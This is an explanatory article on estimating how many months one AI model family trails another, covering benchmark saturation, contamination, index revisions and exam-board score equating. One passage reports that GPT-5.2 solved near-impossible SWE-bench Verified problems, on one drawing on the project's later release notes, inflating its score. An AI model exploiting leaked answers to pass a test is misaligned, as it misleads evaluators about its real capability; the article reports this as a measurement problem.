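# Measuring how far one AI model family lags another when benchmarks saturate and change

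## What does it mean to say that one AI model is months behind another?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often measure the gap between two groups of models in months, saying, for example, that open models are four months behind closed ones or that Chinese models are eight months behind American ones. This means that the trailing group now performs about as well as the leading group did that many months ago. Government testing bodies, research groups and AI companies all publish such figures, which can differ widely even for a single model. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results would have put the lag at about two months.

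The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A model family is normally one developer's line of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, but in discussions of lags it can also mean a looser group, such as all the models from Chinese companies.

Two of these looser groups, open-weight and closed-weight models, come up often. A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an interface the developer controls.

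The frontier is the best capability score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Models that a developer keeps in-house or shares with a few partners do not count, unless a study includes them. A trailing model is one that scores below the frontier on the day it comes out.

### Benchmarks and how they wear out

The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An item is one scored question or task in a benchmark, though some AI indices treat a whole benchmark as a single item. CAISI explains its method by comparing models to students and benchmark tasks to exam questions. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of items it gets right.

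AI benchmarks have short useful lives. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The scores of the top five models must differ by no more than measurement error would produce, and they must be close to the highest level that anyone seems able to reach. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, because the scores of a later generation of models may spread out again.

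For example, in the same CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, where the model has to rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would conclude that there was no gap.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them, which raises its score without raising its capability. Published benchmarks are especially at risk because their questions can end up in the text that developers collect for training. Evaluators respond to both saturation and contamination by replacing the benchmark with a new one, usually harder, on which a score of 60% means something different from 60% on the old one.

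### The score gap and the lag

There are two ways to state how far a model trails. The score gap is the difference in score between the frontier and the trailing model on one date, in points. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and the trailing model reaching it, in days or months. For a trailing model that comes out on date D with score S, the basic formula is

lag = D − T

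where T is the first date on which a frontier model scored at least S.

Take four invented models, all of which sat the same test under the same conditions:

| Model | Position | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | frontier | 1 January 2025 | 40 |
| B | frontier | 1 July 2025 | 55 |
| C | frontier | 1 January 2026 | 70 |
| X | trailing | 1 March 2026 | 52 |

Model X scored 52. Model A scored lower and Model B was the first to exceed 52, so T is 1 July 2025 and the lag is eight months. The score gap on the day X came out was 70 − 52 = 18 points.

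Because the frontier moves in steps, a small change in score can change the lag a lot. If X had scored 56 instead of 52, it would have passed B, T would have moved to 1 January 2026, and the lag would have been two months instead of eight.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, applied this formula to real models. The scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines several benchmarks into one number. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with an index score of 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, 3.4 months earlier. But the closed frontier had moved on by then, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 60. A lag of 3.4 months and a score gap of nine points are both correct descriptions of GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months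 are a statement about the past, and nobody can read off them when an open model will reach 60.

The frontier's speed determines how many months of lag a score gap represents. If the frontier rises steadily by r points a month and the trailing side is g points behind, the frontier was at the trailing side's current score g/r months ago, so the lag is g/r months. In the invented example, the frontier gains 15 points every six months, or 2.5 a month, so a 15-point gap is a lag of six months. The same gap would be a lag of three months if the frontier gained five points a month, and fifteen months if it gained one. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. If the gap grows from 15 points to 20 while the frontier's speed doubles from 2.5 to five points a month, the lag falls from six months to four. An analyst who measures in points could then truthfully report that the trailing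 side is losing ground, while one who measures in months reports that it is catching up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of conversion to compare laboratories. On its capability scale, built from many benchmarks, the frontier had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives about 0.36 years, or a little over four months. The paper concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably a few months apart.

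It is easy to misjudge how many months a gap in index scores represents. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Epoch compared the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out eight and a half months apart, so a reader who took the comparison as a measure of time would think the lag was more than twice as long as Epoch reported. Converting an index score into months requires further choices, and analysts make them differently.

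### Who gets compared, and what the number is for

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese developers with American ones. People often conflate the two comparisons, which is understandable because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). But the groups differ. Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and closed, since Alibaba offers it only through its own interface, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open. If Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, the two lags will diverge.

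The lag also depends on which capability is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, has separate entries for general capability, cybersecurity, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and models small enough to run on consumer hardware. When the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as comparable to the best American ones. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cited a joint US-UK government assessment that put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Both claims could be true if K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things.

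The lag is most directly useful in cyber defence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as preparation time. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but these controls are unavailable for an equally capable model once its weights are public. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the interval to find and repair weaknesses. In July 2026, AISI put the interval at four to seven months. It also warned that this estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

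A second group uses lag estimates to argue about trade and technology policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls on the sale of AI chips to China and for action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The company says that American systems are at least several months ahead, calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain", and argues that the right policies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Nobody could tell whether the policies had met that target without a measurement accurate to within a few months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones. Hedlin starts from AISI's figure of four to seven months and reaches a different conclusion, that the US government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

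A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, says that the assumption that these models "remain safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is that in September 2026 an American developer found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to the six months the report disputes, and Mythos Preview would not count towards the frontier as defined above because only selected partners had access to it. The evidence does support the committees' doubt about how much protection a lag of five or six months gives.

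Finally, some people treat the American lead as time available for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants to gain that time through coordination, without giving up the US lead. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that many years of slowdown are necessary, that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long", and that an international agreement is therefore probably unavoidable. A country that slows down alone can't lose more time than the length of its lead if it wants to stay ahead. An eight-month lead would give a security team twice as long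 to repair its systems as a four-month lead, but the difference isn't decisive for the argument about slowing down, because neither lead would cover even Amodei's year or two.

### The missing common scale

The formula requires the trailing model's score S and the frontier's earlier scores to be on the same scale. To establish a lag of eight months, an analyst needs scores from the same test for today's trailing model, the frontier models of eight months ago, and older models, so that it is clear which earlier model first reached S. The test must also still be hard enough to measure today's trailing model. To say whether the lag has grown or shrunk since 2023, the analyst needs such scores for the whole period.

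No single benchmark has stayed useful long enough to compare early AI models with recent ones, because each covers a limited range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. Two of OpenAI's later models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading.

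New benchmarks also saturate quickly. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. The exact count depends on their assumptions about measurement error. Under other settings, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The count of 29 is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but the study still supports the finding that many benchmarks stop separating the best models while they are fairly new.

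Even when a benchmark can still distinguish between models, the scores needed to compare them may not exist. Two models can be compared directly only if somebody has run both on the same benchmark, and evaluators seldom run old models on new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues collected results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about one in five, even after excluding the models with the fewest results.

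They fitted all the scores to one scale, and Epoch AI does the same in the ECI, continuously adding new data. But the size of a point on such a scale can change. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, and likened this to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the scores that accompany its May 2026 estimate, o3 is at 147.3 and GPT-5 is at 150.0, less than three points apart. Both models were released before the October report, so the change must come from the index and the results used to calculate it.

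## Why does a measured gap change when a test fills up or is replaced?

A score gap depends on the test as well as the two models. Scores flatten out near 0% and near 100%, so the same difference in capability can produce a wide gap on one test and a narrow one on another. The gap therefore changes as a benchmark saturates, and again when evaluators replace it.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

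Test designers often describe the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Capability and difficulty share one scale, and a model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. On an invented test where every question is equally hard, a trailing model one unit above that difficulty scores 73% on average and a leading model three units above it scores 95%, a gap of 22 points. Both sides later release models that are two units better. The new models are three and five units above the test's difficulty, and they score 95% and 99%. The leader is still two units more capable, but the gap in scores has shrunk to 4 points.

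A gap of four points is also harder to tell apart from luck. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error. For a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two models it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 200 questions that comes to about 3.5 points for the first gap and 1.6 points for the second. The first gap is more than six times its standard error, the second only two and a half times, and the usual 95% interval around the second runs from about one point to seven. (If the two models tend to miss the same questions, the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.)

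Suppose an analyst uses these two gaps to estimate when the trailing side will catch up. The gap has closed by 18 points in eight months, or about 2.3 points a month, so a straight line predicts that the remaining four points will disappear in less than two months. Chance error in the second gap alone would widen that prediction to a range of about ten days to nearly four months. Every date in that range is wrong because the trailing side hasn't gained on the leader.

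The lag survives the ceiling better, since analysts calculate it by matching equal scores. The trailing side scores 95% now and the leader scored 95% eight months ago, which gives the correct lag of eight months. What suffers is the precision. In this example the frontier gains a quarter of a unit a month, and near the ceiling that progress barely moves the score:

| Capability above the test's difficulty | Average score | Points gained per month of frontier progress | Standard error of a lag measured at this level, 200 questions |
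|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 73% | 4.9 | 0.9 months |
| 3 units | 95% | 1.1 | 1.9 months |
| 5 units | 99% | 0.2 | 4.9 months |

At the top of the range, the difference between 198 and 199 correct answers is worth almost three months.

### Wrong answer keys and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Errors in the answer key lower the maximum score, and the only way to tell by how much is to check the questions. If a tenth of the invented test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and the two models at three and five units score 86% and 89%. An analyst who assumes the maximum is 100% will think both models have plenty of room to improve on the test. If the analyst then uses the logistic curve to convert the scores back into capability, the gap will appear to be a third of a unit, or about six weeks of frontier progress, when it is really two units, or eight months.

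SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, had this problem. It contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem, and abandoned it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that required one particular way of writing the fix or checked for features missing from the description.

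That is about 82 problems out of 500, so a model with no information beyond what it was given could be expected to reach roughly 84%. The best models were already within about three points of that.

Some models did have information that the problems didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. Those problems are worth six points on SWE-bench Verified, as much as the best score had risen in half a year. A lead of a few points could therefore mean that one model had seen more of the answers.

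Scores also change when maintainers repair a test without replacing it. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and changed SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so that correct programs no longer fail for running slowly.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues, who found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, placed 14 of those in the very high band. Their saturation index is

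S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

S approaches 1 when the top five scores lie well within chance error of each other. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. This is a strong assumption. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 200-question test were 99% and 95%, the index would be 0.64 (moderate saturation), but counting all 200 questions would lower it to 0.002 (very low).

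Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, a higher share than among those less than two years old, although the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The four tests with private questions saturated about as much as the public ones, but four is too few to show that privacy makes no difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

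A full benchmark may still help distinguish models if we compare how they reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took items that the best earlier models had all solved, and gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts in which newer models solved them too. It used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder items. The errors were about a fifth of those from a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one. That baseline is easy to beat, yet in mathematics and science the method failed to beat it in four of ten periods. For early 2025, the method also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Missing a sudden jump like this at the frontier will make the measured lag too small just after the jump.

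### Harder tests and the floor

A harder replacement test can enlarge a gap as much as the ceiling shrank it. If the two models that scored 95% and 99% take a test four units harder, they score 27% and 73%. The gap grows from four points to 46, although neither model has changed.

The gap also shrinks when a test is too hard. Models three and five units below a test's difficulty score 5% and 1%, a gap of four points, the same as at the ceiling. Scores near zero hide the progress of trailing models until they improve enough to score higher. They also make a lag hard to date, because older frontier models all score near zero too, and nobody can tell which one first matched today's trailing model.

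Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give the general rule. Let Δ(z) be the difference between two models' chances of success on a question of difficulty z. The gap on a benchmark with n questions is then

gap = (1/n) × [Δ(z₁) + Δ(z₂) + … + Δ(zₙ)]

Δ depends on the models, but the benchmark's designers choose which difficulties go into the average. Two benchmarks with different mixes of difficulty can therefore give different gaps for the same pair of models, even when both averages are calculated correctly. If one model is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones, the two benchmarks may even put different models ahead.

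Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to match the even spread. Eight had no questions at all across a stretch of at least a tenth of the range. A model that improves only on questions of those difficulties gets the same score as before. Sun and colleagues point out that an even spread isn't necessarily the right target, since a user may care most about hard questions, but few users know the mix of difficulties in the benchmark they choose.

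### The new Artificial Analysis index of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten benchmarks, from version 4.3 to version 5. Comparing the new weights with those that Artificial Analysis had published for version 4.3 in September gives the full list of changes:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Private questions or answers | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 |
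|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | office work | no | 10% | removed |
| SciCode | scientific programming | no | 10% | removed |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | no | 5% | removed |
| GDP.pdf | questions about professional documents | no | 10% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes fit for a real project | yes | none | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research on a computer | no | none | 15% |
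| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge and reasoning | no | 10% | 10%, revised |
| CritPt | research-level physics | yes | 10% | 10%, revised |
| AA-Omniscience | factual recall without invention | yes | 15% | 15%, revised |
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | yes | 15% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | computer tasks by typed command | no | 10% | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | work across business software | yes | 5% | 5% |

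Only 35% of the new index is tests carried over unchanged. Another 35% is revised versions of old tests, and 30% is new tests. Private or held-out material rose from 45% to 60% of the weight, and FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for the whole increase.

The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on both versions of the index. The best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had come out four days earlier. Artificial Analysis' results page for the model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, shows a score of 55 on the old index, and the model scored 46 on the new one. Neither model had changed, but the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 within a week.

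The gap is 12 points only if Moonshot's model counts as open, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights, which it had promised for 4 November. The best models with downloadable weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind.

### Why 3 points became 12

Headroom probably explains part of the change. CritPt's new version has 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 16 points. Assuming both models would solve all 30 omitted questions, the gap on the full 70 would be nine points.

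A ceiling on test scores can only narrow the gap between two models. It can't put the weaker one clearly ahead. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported at the time that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old index, where Kimi scored 55 and Astra 53. On version 5, Kimi scored 46 and Astra 57. If all the tests measured a single capability, making them harder would have widened the gap between the two models without changing their order.

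A change in the point scale presents the same difficulty. Index points have no fixed size. For example, AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis turns into a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 4,000 would halve that test's contribution to every gap. Comparing a model's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings gives a rough measure of how far version 5 stretched the scale as a whole. The difference between those scores grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stretching of that size, whether from more headroom or larger points, would turn a gap of 3 points into one of 4 to 6, leaving at least half of the 12 points unexplained.

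The results give only limited support to the idea that private questions explain the change in the gap. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and a model that owed its score to such tuning would score lower on private questions. But Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders most on Terminal-Bench-Science and the revised Humanity's Last Exam, which are both public. The only private test new to the index was FrontierCode 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and no open model scored above 28%. The test makes up 15% of the index, so that difference adds at least 2.7 points to the gap. Some of it may come from the hidden questions and some from weaker programming.

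The mix of skills tested explains more of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored 37% on the revised Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The index score of a model this uneven depends on how the tests are weighted. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, a difference that contributes almost four index points at a weight of 15%. The new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0, together account for more than six points of the 12-point gap. How much they widened the gap depends on how the two models compared on the tests that were replaced. The order of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra also reversed, so the main cause is most likely a change in the skills tested, with some stretching of the scale as well.

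Much the same thing had happened in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index, which dropped one saturated test and gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out over many steps. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 54 and 52. Under version 4.1, GPT-5.5 fell to 55, Kimi K2.6 to 43 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 doubled from six points to 12, while its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew only from eight to 11, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of Kimi K2.6. An analyst who joined the April and June scores into one line would have seen open models suddenly lose ground, although only the index had changed.

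### Why neither figure is a lag

To turn either score gap into a lag, an analyst needs the date when a frontier model first reached 55 on the old index or 46 on the new one.

The published scores set limits on the lag. When version 4.3 came out in September, the best score on it was 53, so the frontier reached 55 some time after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 55 on 23 October, so its lag on the old index is less than seven weeks. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scores 57, far above Kimi's 46, and Artificial Analysis had already tested GPT-6 Astra by 4 September. The lag on the new index is therefore at least seven weeks, and longer if an older model also scores 46 or more. Using the promised release date of the weights instead of 23 October would add 12 days to both limits.

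The change of index therefore changed both the gap and the lag, but the published totals give no evidence that the lag also quadrupled. On the same day, Artificial Analysis launched a separate scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American closed model on that scale after 93 days, and puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index.

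## How do exam boards compare scores from different tests?

Exam boards have worked for about a century on the problem that AI evaluators now face. They replace their questions regularly, partly to prevent cheating, and a new version of an exam, called a form, is never exactly as hard as the last one. Equating adjusts scores for unintended differences in difficulty between forms, so that scores from different forms are interchangeable. It is the strictest kind of linking, the general term for putting scores from different tests on one scale. A single error in the conversion can affect every candidate's score (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010, *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*).

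The practice began with the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's developers assigned questions to several forms at random, checked how hard each form was, and treated scores as interchangeable across the forms that passed this check. AI developers do much the same when they split one pool of questions at random into a public and a private benchmark. Exam boards usually have to write new questions, so they need data to compare the new form with the old one.

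### Who takes which form

If this year's candidates score higher than last year's, either the candidates are better or the test is easier. Exam boards have three main ways to find out which.

The simplest method is to give both tests to the same group of people, so any difference between the group's two averages should come from the tests. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) warns that candidates may be tired by the second test, or may find hints to its answers in the first. Boards can measure these effects by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order. In AI testing, the equivalent is to run the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark. This design suits AI better than people because models don't get tired and evaluators can start each question in a fresh session. The main obstacles are the cost and the fact that old models become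 unavailable.

A board can also split one large group at random and give each half a different form. The halves should be equally able, so a difference in their averages again comes from the forms. This needs more candidates for the same precision. The method has no close equivalent in AI because there is no large population of models to split at random.

When this year's candidates are a different group from last year's, an exam board can include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both years' tests. If the new group does better on the anchor items, it is probably more able. The College Board first used anchor items to equate scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, in 1941. The AI equivalent is to test last year's models on the old benchmark and this year's on the new one, with some unchanged questions in both.

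### Mean, linear and equipercentile equating

Suppose one group takes an old form of a test and an equivalent group takes a new form. Scores on the old form average 65, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 10. Scores on the new form average 66, with a standard deviation of 12.

Mean equating corrects only for the difference in averages. It subtracts one point from every score on the new form, so 78 becomes 77. Linear equating also corrects for the difference in spread:

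old-form score = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new-form score − new mean)

A score of 78 is one standard deviation above the new average, so it becomes 75, which is one standard deviation above the old average.

Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile rank. If 90% of candidates score 80 or less on the new form and 90% score 78 or less on the old one, an 80 on the new form counts as a 78 on the old one. This method works even when the new form is easier for weak candidates and harder for strong ones, but it needs more data, and boards usually smooth the results to remove random bumps.

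None of these methods can undo saturation. The standard equipercentile method matches the highest score on one form with the highest on the other, even if one form is much harder. Linear equating can produce a converted score above the old form's maximum, but two models that both scored 100% still get the same converted score.

### A worked example with anchor items

When the groups differ, a common solution is chained linear equating, which converts scores from the new form to the anchor and then from the anchor to the old form. Here are some invented results:

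| Group and form | Form mean | Form SD | Anchor mean | Anchor SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's group, old form | 60 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| This year's group, new form | 66 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

To convert a score of 66, the board first finds the matching anchor score in this year's group:

anchor score = 11 + (2/10) × (66 − 66) = 11

It then finds the old-form score that matches 11 in last year's group:

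old-form score = 60 + (10/2) × (11 − 10) = 65

A 66 on the new form is therefore equivalent to a 65 on the old one. The average rose by six points, five from real improvement and one because the new form is easier.

The second step multiplies any error in the anchor by five. If this year's candidates had practised a few of the anchor questions and averaged 11.4 on the anchor, the same calculation would give 67. The board would conclude that the new form was harder than the old and that this year's candidates had improved by seven points.

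Another family of methods uses the anchor to predict how this year's group would have done on the old form. If the correlation between anchor scores and old-form scores is 0.8, the predicted average is 60 + 0.8 × 5 × 1 = 64, and the new form appears to be two points easier instead of one. Moses reports that prediction methods are more accurate when the two groups are similar, and chained methods when they are not. The groups in this example differ by half a standard deviation on the anchor, which favours the chained result. New AI models are often much better than their predecessors, so Moses's finding would usually favour chaining for them too.

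### Choosing the anchors

The usual advice is to use at least 20 anchor items, or enough to make up at least 20% of the test. TIMSS and PIRLS, two international surveys of schoolchildren, use far more. They keep 60% of their items from one round to the next, and *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* reports 126 mathematics items common to the 2007 and 2011 TIMSS tests for eighth-graders.

The anchor should be a smaller version of the whole test, with the same mix of content and about the same average difficulty. Anchor items should appear at similar positions in both forms, because an item can become harder when it comes late or follows different items. Boards also check for differential item functioning, where an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability, and may drop such items from the anchor.

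An anchor can be long enough but still cover too little of the subject matter. The tests that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged into version 5 of its index make up well over 20% of the weight, but all of them involve office documents, business software or typed computer commands. An anchor made from them would contain no research-level science and no test of factual knowledge. A question's position matters less in AI testing when each question starts a fresh session, but changing the prompt or the available tools can have a similar effect.

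The number of test-takers also matters. In *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, Cambridge researchers tested equating methods on groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates. AI analysts can't count on having even 50, since the data that Ho and colleagues collected contain an average of about 35 models per benchmark.

### The conditions for equating

Moses gives six conditions that must hold before scores from two forms of a test are interchangeable. Testing experts treat them as goals, since no real pair of forms meets them perfectly.

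| Condition | What it means for an exam | The corresponding AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms measure the same knowledge and skills. | Evaluators write the new benchmark to the same specification as the old one. |
| Same testing conditions | Candidates get the same instructions, time and aids. | Evaluators give models the same prompts, tools and computing budget on both versions. |
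| Equal and high reliability | Chance affects scores equally, and only a little, on both forms. | Evaluators use enough questions and repeat runs to keep random error equally small on both versions. |
| Equity | Candidates at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one form. | A developer has no reason to prefer that evaluators score its model on one version. |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group supplies the data. | Analysts calculate the conversion from open models and from closed models, and check that the two agree. |
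| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other form and back gives the original score. | An index publisher uses one conversion table in both directions. |

According to testing lore repeated by the National Research Council, a weak student who can choose between forms of a test should take the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of a lucky high score. Luck also raises the measured AI frontier, because the frontier is the best score among several models. If five equally capable models take a test with a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above their true level on average. With a standard error of four points, it will be about 4.7 points above. Switching to a less reliable benchmark would therefore raise the apparent frontier even if no model had improved.

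The symmetry condition rules out using ordinary statistical prediction to convert scores. Suppose two tests both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The best prediction for someone who scored 70 on the first test is 68 on the second, but the best prediction for someone who scored 68 on the second is 66.4 on the first. Each prediction moves the score closer to the average. Converting old AI scores this way would tend to put frontier models too low, since they are by definition far above the average.

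Population invariance matters especially for lags because a lag compares groups of models. If a conversion is more accurate for one group than the other, it distorts the measured lag. A university that accepts two forms of an exam, by contrast, can tolerate a conversion that is slightly wrong for a small group of candidates.

### Weaker kinds of linking

When two tests don't meet these conditions, analysts can still link them, but the results support fewer conclusions. One such link, called a concordance, matches scores on different tests with similar content and uses. The best-known example matches SAT scores with scores on the ACT, a rival admissions test. A concordance holds for the overall group whose scores produced it, but may be wrong for groups within it. A table that converted scores between two companies' AI indices would be a concordance at best.

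Moses cites a proposal that analysts should make a concordance only if the correlation between the two tests is at least 0.866. At that level, knowing a candidate's score on one test halves the uncertainty about their score on the other. In general, the uncertainty falls by 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. When Virginia switched from one commercial test to another in 1997, the correlation between the two eighth-grade mathematics tests was 0.81, which gives a reduction of only 41%. The link still predicted statewide results well, but it was much less consistent for individual school districts.

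A composite adds up scores from tests of different skills, as many AI indices do. Its meaning stays constant only if each part keeps its scale and the correlations between the parts don't change. Projection predicts one test's scores from another's and works in one direction only. In moderation, the loosest kind of linking, analysts match the score distributions of different groups on different tests, or ask judges which performances are equivalent. An expert who decides that a new model is about as good as last year's leader is making that kind of judgement.

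### Tests for different school grades

Vertical scaling puts tests for different school grades on one scale, so a school can follow a child's progress over several years. Test difficulty and student ability both change from grade to grade, while the subject stays roughly the same. This makes vertical scaling the closest match in education to AI evaluation, where models improve quickly and evaluators keep writing harder tests.

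The Binet–Simon test, an early example that appeared in France in 1905, reported its results in units of time. It had tasks for successive ages between 3 and 13, and a child's score was the age whose tasks the child could complete. A ten-year-old who could do only the tasks for eight-year-olds was two years behind, much as an AI model can be eight months behind another. In 1925 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone placed all the Binet–Simon questions on one continuous scale and found them "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges". Sun and colleagues found much the same with AI benchmarks a century later.

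To build a modern vertical scale, test developers usually give neighbouring grades some of the same questions, or give all the grades one special test. They then link grade 3 to grade 4, grade 4 to grade 5, and so on. Many programmes do this with item response theory (IRT), which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale.

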